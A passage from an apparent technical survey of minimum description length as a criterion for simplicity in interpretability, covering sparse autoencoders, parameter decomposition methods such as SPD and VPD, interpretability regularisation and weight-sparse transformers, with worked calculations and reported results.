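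For language models, the paper gives only a calculation. A public SAE for GPT-2 has 25,000 entries, with an average of 65 active. At 7 bits per value, the formula above gives 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 bits for sending the 768 raw activations at the same precision. At the sparse extreme, Ayonrinde and colleagues imagine a dictionary with an entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. They give it a description length of 13,993 bits, which seems to be a mistake. Naming one entry takes 1,999 bits, and a reply to a reader of the forum version explains that they multiplied this by the 7 bits for the value. Their own formula adds the two numbers, giving 2,006 bits. The SAE still has the shortest description, but by a much smaller margin, and it is the least accurate of the three.

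### Whether to count the dictionary

Leaving out the dictionary can determine which SAE is simpler. Suppose two SAEs have the same error on a network with 768 activations per token, and every number takes 8 bits. One SAE has 2¹⁴ (about 16,000) dictionary entries with 32 active, and the other has 2²⁰ (about a million) with 16 active.

A slightly better code than the one behind the earlier formula names the whole set of active entries at once, since their order doesn't matter. The number of bits per token is then

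log₂ (number of ways to choose the active entries) + 8 × (number active).

The description takes about 330 + 256 = 586 bits with the narrower SAE and 276 + 128 = 404 bits with the wider one. Each dictionary entry takes 768 × 8 = 6,144 bits, so the wider dictionary takes 64 times as many bits as the narrower one.

| | 2¹⁴ entries, 32 active | 2²⁰ entries, 16 active |
|---|---|---|
| Codes, per token | 586 bits | 404 bits |
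| Dictionary | 101 million bits | 6.44 billion bits |
| Total for 1 million tokens | 0.69 billion bits | 6.85 billion bits |
| Total for 100 million tokens | 58.7 billion bits | 46.8 billion bits |

The wider SAE uses about 182 fewer bits per token, but its dictionary is larger, so its total description is shorter than the narrower SAE's only beyond about 35 million tokens. With the cruder formula, the two codes take 704 and 448 bits per token, and the threshold drops to about 25 million. For fewer than about 18,000 tokens, sending the raw activations takes fewer bits than using either SAE. Someone who wants to explain a single conversation could therefore reach a different answer from someone who wants to explain a network's behaviour across the internet, even if both use MDL.

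There are reasonable arguments both for and against counting the SAE's parameters in the description length. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) assumes that sender and receiver agree on the SAE beforehand, so its parameters add nothing to the description length. This suits a reader who already knows the dictionary. But someone who sees a million features for the first time has to learn what they mean, and for them the dictionary may be most of the explanation.

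If the bits needed to describe the dictionary aren't counted, a lookup table can also give the shortest description. With a dictionary that lists every activation recorded over a billion tokens, naming an entry takes only 30 bits and reproduces the activation exactly, compared with 1,405 bits for the GPT-2 SAE. Spreading the dictionary's bits over more data doesn't lower the number per activation, because the table grows with the data. Counting the dictionary's bits rules out the table, and so does testing on new activations, as Ayonrinde and colleagues did with the MNIST images. They acknowledge in the forum version that their criterion can't always exclude such solutions.

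### Finding features and then describing them

Researchers usually interpret an activation with an SAE by finding which features are active and then looking up a description of each one, often written by a language model from examples of text where the feature is active. This gives a definite answer only if each activation has a single best code, which a standard SAE doesn't guarantee.

Suppose a dictionary contains directions f₁, f₂ and f₃, where f₃ = f₂ − αf₁. (Dictionary entries have length one, so f₃ needs rescaling, but this doesn't affect the argument.) Then

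f₁ + f₂ = (1 + α)f₁ + f₃.

Both sides have two active features and produce the same activation, so L0 and reconstruction error don't distinguish between them. One explanation uses the description of f₂ and the other the description of f₃. The two explanations would be equivalent if the descriptions were perfect, but real descriptions are rough, so the explanations can differ widely.

In Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, a layer 16 SAE with about 16,000 entries has three features that approximately fit the pattern with α = 0.01. Their published descriptions explain one combination purely in terms of symbols and the other in terms of expressing inability. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because with α that small, f₂ and f₃ should point in almost the same direction. If the relation holds closely, the conflict is mainly between two labels for nearly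 the same vector. The example does show that the labels are unreliable.

The encoder outputs one particular code, but a different encoder trained for the same dictionary could output another. Comparing the sums of the values would also break the tie, but it would add a third criterion that needs its own justification. The proposed fix is to choose the code with the shortest description length. For example, when α = 3, f₁ has the value 1 in one code and 4 in the other. If f₁ is usually close to 1 and rarely reaches 4, the value 4 takes more bits to send, so this rule selects the first code.

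This repair depends on knowing how often f₁ takes each value, which researchers estimate from an encoder's output. An encoder that usually produced the second code would make 4 a common value and could reverse the result. Description length makes ties much less likely once researchers have agreed on a code for the values, but it doesn't determine which code they should use.

### What larger dictionaries find

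Leask and colleagues (2025) give evidence against a single correct dictionary in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. When they moved features from a larger SAE into a smaller one, some improved the smaller SAE, so it had lacked information. They also trained SAEs on the dictionaries of other SAEs and found that features in large dictionaries often break down into combinations of features from smaller ones. They suggest either looking for another way to find canonical units or choosing the dictionary size that suits the task. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results for SAEs on practical tasks and made SAE research a lower priority.

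In October 2026, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg reported a more favourable result in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 entries on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 entries had a match in every larger SAE. Their standard for a match is fairly loose, allowing an angle of up to about 45 degrees, but random directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to 90 degrees apart. Some general features, such as one for words starting with "a", disappeared in medium-sized SAEs and returned in the largest. The "a" feature no longer disappeared when they let the smaller SAEs use as many active features as the largest. They suggest that splitting may result mainly from forcing too much sparsity.

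Peng and colleagues also prove a uniqueness theorem. Suppose a dictionary describes every activation exactly with at most K features, and the activations explore every combination of features richly enough. Then every exact dictionary needs at least K features for some activations, and one with fewer entries needs at least 2K for some. (They call K the "description length", though it counts features, not bits.) The theorem is consistent with Dorrell's result that the best wide dictionary has an entry for each data point, because his result concerns a finite dataset, which a lookup table can cover, while the theorem requires the dictionary to work for every combination. But the theorem assumes that activations are sparse sums of fixed directions, and the experiments don't cover models that generate text.

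Even if such features exist, the shortest description may not keep them apart. Mencattini and colleagues prove, for a simplified model in which the true concepts are known, that an SAE with a limited number of active features can reduce its error by merging concepts that often occur together. An SAE that keeps the concepts separate needs more active features to reconstruct the activations at least as well. Something similar happens in the example of A and B, where MDL creates an entry for "both" if the two occur together often enough. Ayonrinde and colleagues accept this as efficient. Mencattini and colleagues give a feature a score of 0 if it matches a single concept, and an entry that combines two concepts equally scores 0.5 on their scale.

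Researchers have started using MDL to compare SAEs with other methods. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) applies it to a method whose features are small groups of directions that become active together. At the same error, this method described the activations of DINOv3, an image model, in fewer bits than an ordinary SAE at every width and sparsity tested. It is harder to check whether a shorter description is also easier to understand. Mencattini and colleagues derived conditions that any good measure of concept mixing should satisfy, and tested existing measures on SAEs for Gemma and GPT-2. None of the widely used measures clearly passed, and the ones that need the most computation, which rely on a language model to describe the features, did worse than much simpler ones.

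## Parameter decomposition as short descriptions of weights

Even a good dictionary of features doesn't describe how a network computes one layer's activations from the previous layer's. Parameter decomposition starts instead with the weights, which determine that computation. It looks for a way to split them into simple components that add up to the original weights, with only a few components needed for each input. Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq, Lee Sharkey and their collaborators published three versions of the method between January 2025 and April 2026. They changed the definition of "simple" twice, first to reduce the compute the method needed and then because unrelated computations could count as a single component.

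A rank-one matrix shows how an input can leave some of the weights unused. The matrix is the product uvᵀ of two vectors, and it adds u to the output, multiplied by the dot product of v and the incoming activations. When that dot product is zero, the matrix contributes nothing, and a researcher can delete it without changing the result. Every weight matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices, but there are infinitely many ways to choose them.

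### Low rank as simplicity

The first version is attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). Braun and colleagues derived it from an imagined message that lists, for each input, the components the network uses. If there are C components, the message takes

Σ (log₂ C + α × rank)

bits. The sum runs over the components in use, and a component's rank is the total over all the matrices it includes. Naming a component takes log₂ C bits, and α is the number of bits for stating how strongly each rank-one part acts.

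Suppose every input uses two rank-one matrices either together or not at all. With 1,024 components and α = 8, describing them takes 36 bits as separate components and 26 as one, because the merged component needs only one name. If some inputs use only one of the two matrices, the merged component wastes α bits on the other for each of those inputs. A larger α therefore leads to smaller components, until every component has rank one. α is originally a level of precision, but Braun and colleagues treat it as a setting for how finely the method divides the network.

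APD minimises smoother substitutes for this count. It penalises singular values instead of rank, and it fixes the number of active components, which it selects by using gradients to estimate each component's influence.

Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks whose parts they already knew. One network passed five input features through two dimensions, so its weight matrix had five columns, one per feature, but only rank two. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting a matrix, would find at most two parts. APD found five components that pointed in almost the same directions as the columns (average cosine similarity 0.998, where 1 is exact) but were about 11% too short. Braun and colleagues suspected that the penalty on singular values, which is lower for smaller components, conflicted with reproducing the output. Another network computed 100 functions with 50 neurons.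 APD recovered a component for each function, though some components also computed part of another function.

Rank also depends on how a network is divided into layers. The same step can have a higher total rank when a network spreads it over two layers instead of one. Braun and colleagues wanted a measure that would treat the two cases alike, and tentatively suggested a version of the learning coefficient from singular learning theory.

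### Rank-one pieces and random masks

APD was impractical for larger networks because every component is as big as the network. Splitting 28 million weights into 10,000 components would mean storing 280 billion numbers. A researcher also had to guess in advance how many components an input uses, and gradient-based estimates of a component's influence can be badly wrong. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) addressed all three problems.

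Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces called subcomponents. For a 768-by-3,072 matrix, each subcomponent takes 3,840 numbers, compared with 2.4 million for the whole matrix. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns. Since every subcomponent has rank one, SPD needs no penalty on rank. A rank-three mechanism appears as three subcomponents, which a researcher has to group afterwards. This is what happens in APD's formula when α is very large.

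SPD also replaces the gradient estimates with a test of whether the network can do without a piece. For each piece and each input, a small trained network predicts a causal importance g between 0 and 1. SPD then multiplies the piece by a mask

m = g + (1 − g) r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the piece stays intact. If g is 0, the mask can be anything from 0, which deletes the piece, to 1, which leaves it alone. With g = 0.6 and r = 0.5, the mask is 0.8.

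During training, SPD runs the network with masked pieces and penalises any difference from the original output. The easiest way to avoid a difference would be to give every piece an importance of 1, so SPD also penalises the sum of gᵖ over all pieces. A piece then keeps a high importance only if damaging it would change the output. Bushnaq and colleagues report that SPD recovered the known parts of all the toy networks from the APD experiments, and of two harder ones that they could not decompose properly with APD.

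### Ruling out a lookup table

A decomposition can be accurate and need few components per input even if those components aren't parts of the network. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) show this by constructing a spurious decomposition. For every training input, they make up a component that gives the right output on that input by itself. They then add one more component, equal to the original weights minus all the others, so that the components add up exactly to the original weights. Each training input needs only one component, and every training output is correct, even though they made the components without examining how the network computes its outputs.

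Suppose the network is a single weight of 2 that multiplies its input, and there are 1,000 training inputs. Each input gets its own component with the value 2, and the leftover component is 2 − 2,000 = −1,998, so all the components together sum to 2. On any training input, that input's component alone also gives a weight of 2. But if a researcher keeps the components for two inputs and deletes the rest, the weight becomes 4 and the output doubles.

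The lookup table therefore fails if the output must stay the same when a researcher deletes any combination of the unused components, fully or partly. Deleting all of them at once is too weak a test. The stricter test also lets researchers combine explanations, because the components that explain one input can stay in place while the network processes another.

Braun and colleagues had already stated this requirement and given an earlier form of the argument, but APD only estimates whether a decomposition meets it. SPD tests random combinations of pieces, but when there are thousands of pieces, independent random masks are unlikely to produce the combinations that do the most damage. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained with random masks alone, they could still find masks that made the reconstruction worse than random.

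Their 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), therefore also searches for harmful masks. An optimiser called the adversary adjusts the values of r by gradient ascent to move the output as far as possible from the original, and training then makes the pieces more robust to the resulting masks. The adversary can't alter a piece with an importance of 1.

An unrestricted adversary would be too strict, though. Suppose 1,000 unused circuits each add a stray +0.01 or −0.01 to an output. If the signs are random, the total is typically about 0.3 in size, but an adversary could raise it to about 5 by deleting only the negative contributions. To prevent the adversary from exploiting noise like this, Bushnaq and colleagues make it keep each piece's r fixed across a whole batch of inputs when they evaluate a decomposition.

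### When rank one is not simple enough

A rank-one piece can still combine unrelated computations. If eight circuits add to the output in the same direction u but respond to different directions v₁ to v₈, their sum is u(v₁ + … + v₈)ᵀ, which also has rank one. Bushnaq and colleagues take this case from a theoretical construction that fits 64 circuits into layers 21 neurons wide, where groups of eight circuits share neurons. In practice, they also found that some pieces seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether the activations pointed along the piece's input direction v or the opposite way.

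Suppose each of the eight circuits is active on 100 tokens, and no two are active on the same token. Write s for the number of tokens on which a piece is important (more exactly, the sum of gᵖ over tokens). The importance penalty is the sum of s over all pieces, which is 800 whether or not the circuits are merged, so it gives no reason to separate them. VPD adds a frequency penalty,

Σ s log₂(1 + s).

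The merged piece scores 800 × log₂ 801, or about 7,717. The separate pieces score 8 × 100 × log₂ 101, or about 5,327. (VPD divides both penalties by the number of tokens in the batch, which doesn't affect the comparison.)

This seems backwards for a description length, since an ordinary code gives frequent items shorter codewords. Each of the eight separate pieces is an eighth as common as the merged one, so with codeword lengths of −log₂ P, its codeword is 3 bits longer. Over 800 tokens, merging would save 2,400 bits.

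The frequency penalty is about the precision of a piece's own numbers instead of the length of its name. Rounding the numbers to b bits leaves an error proportional to 2⁻ᵇ. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that an error of size δ does harm proportional to δⁿ on each token that uses the piece, and no harm elsewhere. The total harm is then proportional to s × 2⁻ⁿᵇ. Keeping it below a fixed limit requires

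b > (1/n) log₂ s + constant.

If n is 2, a piece that matters on 800 tokens needs 1.5 more bits per number than one that matters on 100. If the description of each token also includes the pieces that token uses, the sender transmits a piece's bits s times, so the total contains a term that grows like s log₂ s.

The result depends on that repetition. If the sender transmitted each piece only once, the eight separate pieces would take eight times as many numbers at slightly lower precision, and merging them would again give the shorter description. The argument for separating them therefore suits a reader who studies one input at a time and would otherwise have to take in seven irrelevant circuits along with the one in use. Bushnaq and colleagues say they chose the formula largely through experiment and aren't confident that it is the best choice.

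The frequency penalty alone would also reward splitting up a genuine mechanism. One circuit active on 800 tokens would incur a smaller penalty if split into eight specialised versions, each active on 100, much as an SAE's sparsity penalty favours ever narrower features. Requiring the output to hold up when any combination of the unimportant pieces is deleted prevents this. In the example of the merged circuits, the activations that drive one circuit have no component in the directions of the other seven, so keeping or deleting those seven makes no difference. Specialised versions of a single circuit would all respond to similar activations, so the output would be too large if they stayed in place on tokens where they were supposedly unimportant.

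VPD minimises a weighted sum of five terms:

| Term | What it penalises | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Change in the output under the most harmful masks found | 0.5 |
| Stochastic reconstruction | Change in the output under random masks | 0.5 |
| Importance minimality | The number of pieces that matter on each token | 0.0002 |
| Frequency minimality | Pieces that matter on many tokens | 0.0001 |
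| Remainder size | The squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the pieces | 10,000,000 |

The remainder is whatever the pieces leave out. VPD treats it as an extra component with an importance of 0, so the components always sum to the original weights, but the network has to work without the remainder. Both minimality terms use gᵖ to approximate a count of the pieces used. Training starts with p = 2, which is easier to optimise, and steadily lowers it to 0.4. An importance of 0.1 then contributes 0.4 to the sum instead of 0.01, which is much closer to counting the piece as used.

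The weights in the table aren't comparable because the terms have different units. Researchers usually have to tune several of them for each new network. If the weight on importance is too high, the pieces no longer reproduce the output well, and if it is too low, too many pieces are active at once. A two-part message counts a bit of error the same as a bit of model, but in VPD the researcher chooses how much each counts relative to the other.

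### Grouping the pieces

A mechanism may need several pieces, possibly in different layers. Bushnaq and colleagues group the pieces with an explicit MDL criterion, which is APD's formula applied to pieces that training has already found. With k groups, where group i contains rᵢ pieces and is active on sᵢ tokens, the cost is

Σ sᵢ (log₂ k + α rᵢ).

A group is active if any of its pieces is. The two parts of the cost correspond to two kinds of receiver. A receiver who already has the full dictionary of groups needs only the indices of the active ones, at log₂ k bits each. A receiver who gets the description of a single token in isolation also needs the weights, and α determines how much this second part adds to the cost.

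The algorithm starts with every piece in its own group and merges two groups at a time. It chooses each merge at random from the few that give the lowest objective value, to avoid getting stuck with a poor early choice. It continues until one group is left, then goes back to the point where merging stopped lowering the objective.

The value of α strongly affects which pieces get merged. For two equally common pieces among 10,000 groups, merging shortens the description at α = 1 if more than about 13% of the tokens that use one also use the other. The threshold rises to 60% at α = 10 and 94% at α = 100. The MDL principle doesn't determine which value is right. Bushnaq and colleagues didn't tune α carefully, and they rarely used the groups because the individual pieces were usually interpretable already. Their algorithm also compares activity only on the same token, so it can miss mechanisms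 whose parts act on different tokens.

### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues used VPD to decompose 24 matrices in their 67-million-parameter language model, all except those that convert tokens to activations and back. These 24 matrices contain about 28 million weights. Of the 38,912 pieces available, 9,972 were live at the end of training, meaning that their average importance was above one in a million. The model uses an average of about 205 of these live pieces per token.

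The method doesn't clearly shorten the description of the whole network. The live pieces contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, depending on which matrices they belong to, compared with 28 million in the original matrices. The method does reduce what a reader has to examine for each token, since 205 pieces contain at most 0.8 million numbers, or under 3% of the original. These counts exclude the network that predicts which pieces matter. For VPD, this is a transformer with about 540 million parameters, judging from its listed dimensions, or eight times as many as the language model. A reader who is given a list of the important pieces doesn't need this network, just as they don't need an SAE's encoder, but they do need it to predict which pieces a new input will use.

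The decomposed model's accuracy depends on what happens to the pieces judged unimportant. The original model has a cross-entropy, or average prediction error per token, of 2.71. Removing only the remainder and keeping every piece intact raises it to 2.72. It rises to 2.84 with random masks, to 2.94 when only the pieces with non-zero importance are present, and to 3.02 when only those with an importance above 0.5 are. At 2.94, the decomposed model predicts only about as well as the original did 12% of the way through its training.

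The adversary does much more damage. After 20 steps of optimisation, it finds masks that produce a divergence of 0.83 between the original model's predictions and the decomposed model's. After 80 steps the divergence is 3.8, and after 320 steps it is 40.2. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in its vocabulary equal probability would diverge from the original by at most 10.8. So removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces ruins the predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want complete robustness, but they think substantially more is achievable. They are unsure whether the current decomposition is robust enough for combining explanations of single inputs into an account of the whole model.

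The evidence against feature splitting is better. They repeated the decomposition with half to four times as many pieces available, and the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (under a different cutoff from the one that gives 9,972). For comparison, they trained transcoders, relatives of SAEs that predict a layer's output from its input using a few features from a large dictionary. The number of features the transcoders used grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary. When they enlarged one transcoder from about 4,000 features to 32,000, 57% of the features in the small version had more than one close match in the large one. The figure was 2.7% between the smallest and largest VPD decompositions.

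Many pieces have recognisable roles. In the second layer, one responds to the word "it" and another to conjunctions such as "and" and "but". Others correspond to steps that researchers had found hard to separate. Attention layers move information between tokens, using several units called heads in parallel. Two pieces in the second layer, which matter on 97% and almost 100% of tokens, together direct attention to recent tokens in several heads. Deleting one of them greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while deleting most other pieces of the same matrix had little effect. The frequency penalty is large for such common pieces, but VPD has not split them.

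In a broader test, Bushnaq and colleagues showed a language model several texts that activate a piece and one that doesn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. After they excluded importances below 0.1, the model did about as well with VPD's pieces as with ordinary transcoder features.

However, the pieces are not very reproducible. Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD from several random starting points and matched each piece to the most similar one in another run. The average cosine similarity was about 0.5 for the directions u and v, and 0.28 for the complete rank-one pieces. Both are well above the values for untrained pieces (0.13 and 0.01), but transcoders trained in the usual way reached 0.81 for features within a layer and 0.61 for features that span layers. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions. If so, fixing a simplicity criterion in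 advance reduces the number of acceptable explanations but still leaves more than one.

### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues compared accuracy by replacing all four of the model's MLP layers (the layers that process each token separately) with either transcoders or VPD's pieces, then measuring how much cross-entropy increased for a given number of active parts. Choosing what to count as a part also means choosing a simplicity measure. A rank-one piece has more parameters than an ordinary transcoder feature, each MLP layer has two matrices to decompose, and a feature in a cross-layer transcoder affects several layers at once. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore counted active parts per matrix, active parts per layer after adjusting for these differences, and total active parameters. Cross-entropy increased less with VPD on all three measures.

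That comparison favoured VPD, because VPD is trained on the model's final output, while the transcoders had been trained to match activations layer by layer. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained the transcoders on the final output too, VPD lost its advantage. Transcoders with 16 active features per layer raised the cross-entropy by about 0.23, while VPD raised it by about 0.42. Some transcoders with 32 active features per layer raised it by 0.18.

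But the transcoders did well only under the conditions they were trained in. Some were trained with every layer receiving the original model's activations, and others with each layer receiving the output of the replaced layers before it, errors included. When either kind was evaluated under the other's conditions, the increase grew to between 1.6 and 3.5, while VPD's stayed between about 0.32 and 0.42 throughout. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the transcoders trained with errors had learned to compensate for one another's mistakes instead of reproducing what each layer computes. If so, a researcher who looked only at sparsity and output error would have chosen the less mechanistically faithful explanation.

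### Weights and computation

A short description of the weights isn't necessarily a short description of what the network computes with them. Suppose two pieces contribute 3 and −2 to a neuron that replaces negative totals with zero. Together they produce an output of 1, but separately they would produce 3 and 0. A complete explanation therefore has to cover how the active pieces combine, which a list of pieces doesn't do. Conversely, a matrix that copies 768 activations unchanged has the highest possible rank, 768, but its computation takes one sentence to describe.

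Bushnaq and colleagues traced which pieces influence which others when the model closes a bracket or chooses a gendered pronoun. Their graphs show the strength of each influence but not its mathematical form, so nobody could calculate the model's output from a graph alone. In a preliminary study of how pieces combine at neurons, the interactions seemed simpler than the worst case, though Bushnaq and colleagues consider this far from definitive.

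They therefore treat short descriptions of the weights as only a proxy for short descriptions of the computation. They still have no principled, general measure of how simple a piece's computation is.

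## Regularisation that trains a network to be simple

A decomposition can find a short description of a network only if one exists. Regularisation changes the network during training so that a short description does exist. Both approaches need a measure of simplicity and could use the same one, but a poor measure causes different problems in each.

### Two objectives

Let f be a network, E an explanation of it and C a measure of complexity. Someone who explains a trained network looks for the E that minimises

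d(E, f) + λ C(E),

where d is the error of E as a description of f. Someone who regularises looks for the f that minimises

L(f) + γ R(f),

where L is the network's error on its task and R is a penalty. Ideally, R(f) would be the complexity of the simplest accurate explanation of f. The researcher sets λ and γ, which determine how much simplicity counts.

| | Explaining a trained network | Regularising a network |
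|---|---|---|
| What the search adjusts | The explanation | The network's weights |
| What stays fixed | The network | The training data and the penalty |
| What simplicity competes with | Accuracy about the network | Performance on the task |
| What can go wrong | The explanation is too long, or short but wrong about the internal steps | The network performs worse, or scores as simple without being easier to understand |

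*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* gives an example of a short but wrong explanation. In a toy network with known logic, the transcoders could rewrite a multi-step computation as a sum of single steps that matched the network's behaviour.

The argument for regularisation is that ordinary training does not favour networks a person can follow. Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, add that a deep network usually has many solutions of similar accuracy. A penalty might therefore steer training towards a more interpretable one with little loss of accuracy.

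### Penalising the size of a decision tree

Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, started from Lipton's test of whether a person can step through a model's calculations. They train a decision tree to reproduce the network's yes-or-no predictions on N training inputs, and then penalise the network by the average number of questions the tree asks:

Ω(W) = (1/N) Σ (questions the tree asks about input xₙ),

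where W stands for the network's weights. They preferred this to the tree's total number of nodes, which would penalise a tree that deals with most inputs quickly but needs elaborate logic for a few outliers.

Gradient descent can't minimise Ω directly, because training a tree isn't differentiable. Wu and colleagues therefore trained a second, smaller network to predict Ω from the main network's weights, and minimised that prediction instead. They kept retraining the smaller network on recent examples, since early ones become less relevant as the main network's weights change.

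They tested the method on hourly records of 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis, the treatment histories of 53,236 patients with HIV, and speech from 630 people. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. On the sepsis data, when the mimicking trees applied an average of 2 to 10 tests per prediction, tree-regularised networks had an AUC 0.05 to 0.1 higher than networks trained with penalties on the absolute (L1) or squared (L2) size of the weights. They retrained the second network only occasionally, which kept the average extra training time small.

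A sepsis specialist thought the tree for mechanical ventilation was sensible because it used measures of breathing. The tree for deaths in hospital gave a high risk to some young patients without organ failure and a low risk to some with organ failure, which led to hypotheses about variables missing from the data.

The trees agreed with their networks on 81% to 93% of test examples, depending on the task. A reader of *One Way to Think About ML Transparency*, a forum post about this method, asked what happens if something goes wrong in a case where the tree and the network disagree. The post's author had no good answer. Another reader asked why anyone would keep the network if the tree is interpretable.

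Wu and colleagues found that the networks predicted better than trees trained directly on the data, but that accuracy is for the networks themselves rather than the trees that mimic them. If the mimicking tree is as accurate as its network, a doctor could use the tree alone, and the network would only have been a good way to train it. If the tree is less accurate, the network's advantage over it comes entirely from cases that the tree doesn't explain.

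One tree may also be too simple for everything a network has to do. Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues later allowed a separate tree for each region that experts define beforehand, such as surgical and non-surgical patients in intensive care.

### Penalising poor explanations

Some explanations cover only a single prediction. LIME, a popular tool for producing them, takes an input x and fits a simple function g, usually linear, to the network's outputs on similar inputs. Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, measure the error of such an explanation by

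F = average of (g(x′) − f(x′))² over inputs x′ near x.

LIME minimises F plus a penalty on g, with the network fixed. Plumb and colleagues instead train the network so that F can be small. Around each training input, they sample m points, fit the best linear function to the network's outputs, and add the remaining squared error to the training loss:

R(f, x) = (1/m) Σ (f(x′ⱼ) − βᵀx′ⱼ)²,

where β contains the fitted coefficients. A simple network, on this definition, is one that is almost linear near each input. The number of coefficients doesn't matter. One of their datasets has 102 features, and a linear model that used all of them would incur no penalty, although a reader would have to look through 102 numbers. Plumb and colleagues note that the penalty could easily favour sparse explanations instead.

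The experiments used seven regression datasets and a dataset of hospital deaths. On the regression datasets, the error of the explanations fell by more than half in many cases and by about a fifth in the weakest case. Predictions became more accurate on three of these datasets and stayed about as accurate on the others.

Plumb and colleagues also ran a user study with 60 people recruited online, and excluded six who had taken an extreme number of steps, probably by clicking at random. Participants had to bring a model's predicted house price up into a target range by changing one feature at a time, and saw a new explanation after each change. They needed 8.00 steps on average with the regularised model and 11.45 with an ordinary one. The regularised model's explanations were more useful according to 28 participants, while 11 chose the ordinary model's and 15 had no preference. Some who preferred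 the ordinary model said they reached the target faster with it, possibly because its predicted price sometimes jumped into the range by accident.

Plumb and colleagues conclude that their measures of explanation quality remain good proxies even after training has optimised them directly. This is rare evidence from real users, but the users' task depended on predicting the effect of small changes, which is almost exactly what the penalty rewards. It is weaker evidence about whether the explanations would help someone find a fault in the model.

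Later researchers penalised features of the network's internal structure. Ziming Liu, Eric Gan and Max Tegmark, for example, took simplicity to mean short wiring. According to the research institute IAIFI, their method penalises long-range connections so that the network forms visible modules.

### Weight-sparse transformers

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* describes an attempt to train untangled networks from the start. Earlier researchers had tried to untangle dense networks, in which each neuron connects to thousands of others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code and set most of their weights to exactly zero.

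After every training step, the researchers kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The fraction they kept started at 100% and usually fell to its target over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero. Because this is a hard limit rather than a penalty, a network can't exceed it even when doing so would improve its predictions. They also limited activations, but less strictly, keeping the largest quarter at each point.

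To measure interpretability, they wrote 20 tasks that each require a choice between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could still do the task to a set standard. The circuit is made of nodes, which are neurons, attention channels or points where a layer reads or writes information. The search deletes a node by freezing it at its average activation. The size of the circuit is the number of non-zero weights, or edges, between the remaining nodes.

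Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with similar prediction error. The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records which type it is, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string.

A second circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause a mistake, and the full model made that mistake. A confirmed prediction like this is better evidence of understanding than a small edge count.

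The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as dense models of comparable ability, partly because current chips are designed to multiply dense blocks of numbers. Among models of the same total size, sparser ones also predict less well. Making the models larger improves the trade-off, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, reports that researchers still struggle to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

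Models with the same number of non-zero weights can have different description lengths. When Gao and colleagues made a model larger but kept the number of non-zero weights fixed, it predicted better and had smaller circuits. Yet the larger model takes more bits to describe, because the non-zero weights have to be identified from among more weights. Identifying a million non-zero weights takes about 8.1 million bits in a model with 100 million weights, and about 11.4 million bits in a model with a billion. A strict MDL penalty would count the extra bits against the larger model.

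Gao and colleagues got a different ranking of the models again when they tested whether they could replace each node's activation with one of two values, which would make the activation easier to describe. The results were noisy, but at a fixed total size this generally worked better in models with more non-zero weights, even though sparser models had smaller circuits.

### What the follow-up work found

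*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) reports a replication on models trained on short stories. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits, most clearly in two of three tasks. Drori then ran the circuit search on a nonsense task, in which "is" should follow a male name and "when" a female one. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes with over 95% accuracy. The circuit for the real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes.

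Another test used sentences that name two people, where the correct pronoun refers to the first. During the search, the two people always had different genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. Many of the circuits did this and failed when both people had the same gender. The full model got 81% of those cases right, so it must have been using the first name.

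Drori blames the method used to search for circuits, not weight-sparse training. But the 16-fold figure comes from the same kind of search, so it is still unclear whether sparse models keep their advantage when researchers require the circuits to be faithful. A commenter on the post who works on parameter decomposition had seen similar failures, and recommended VPD's remedy of deleting random or adversarially chosen subsets of the unused parts.

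*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) offers further evidence that doesn't depend on circuit size. It found that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models could be explained one at a time, which was not true of dense models. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) treats the level of sparsity as a factor that may affect conclusions about circuits. For one of its main comparisons, it fixed the proportion of zeros at 75% in advance, partly to keep the graphs readable.

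### Other definitions of simplicity

*Circuit Condensation* (2026) proposes further training that concentrates the circuit behind a particular behaviour. This training aims to simplify only that circuit, so the rest of the network could remain complicated.

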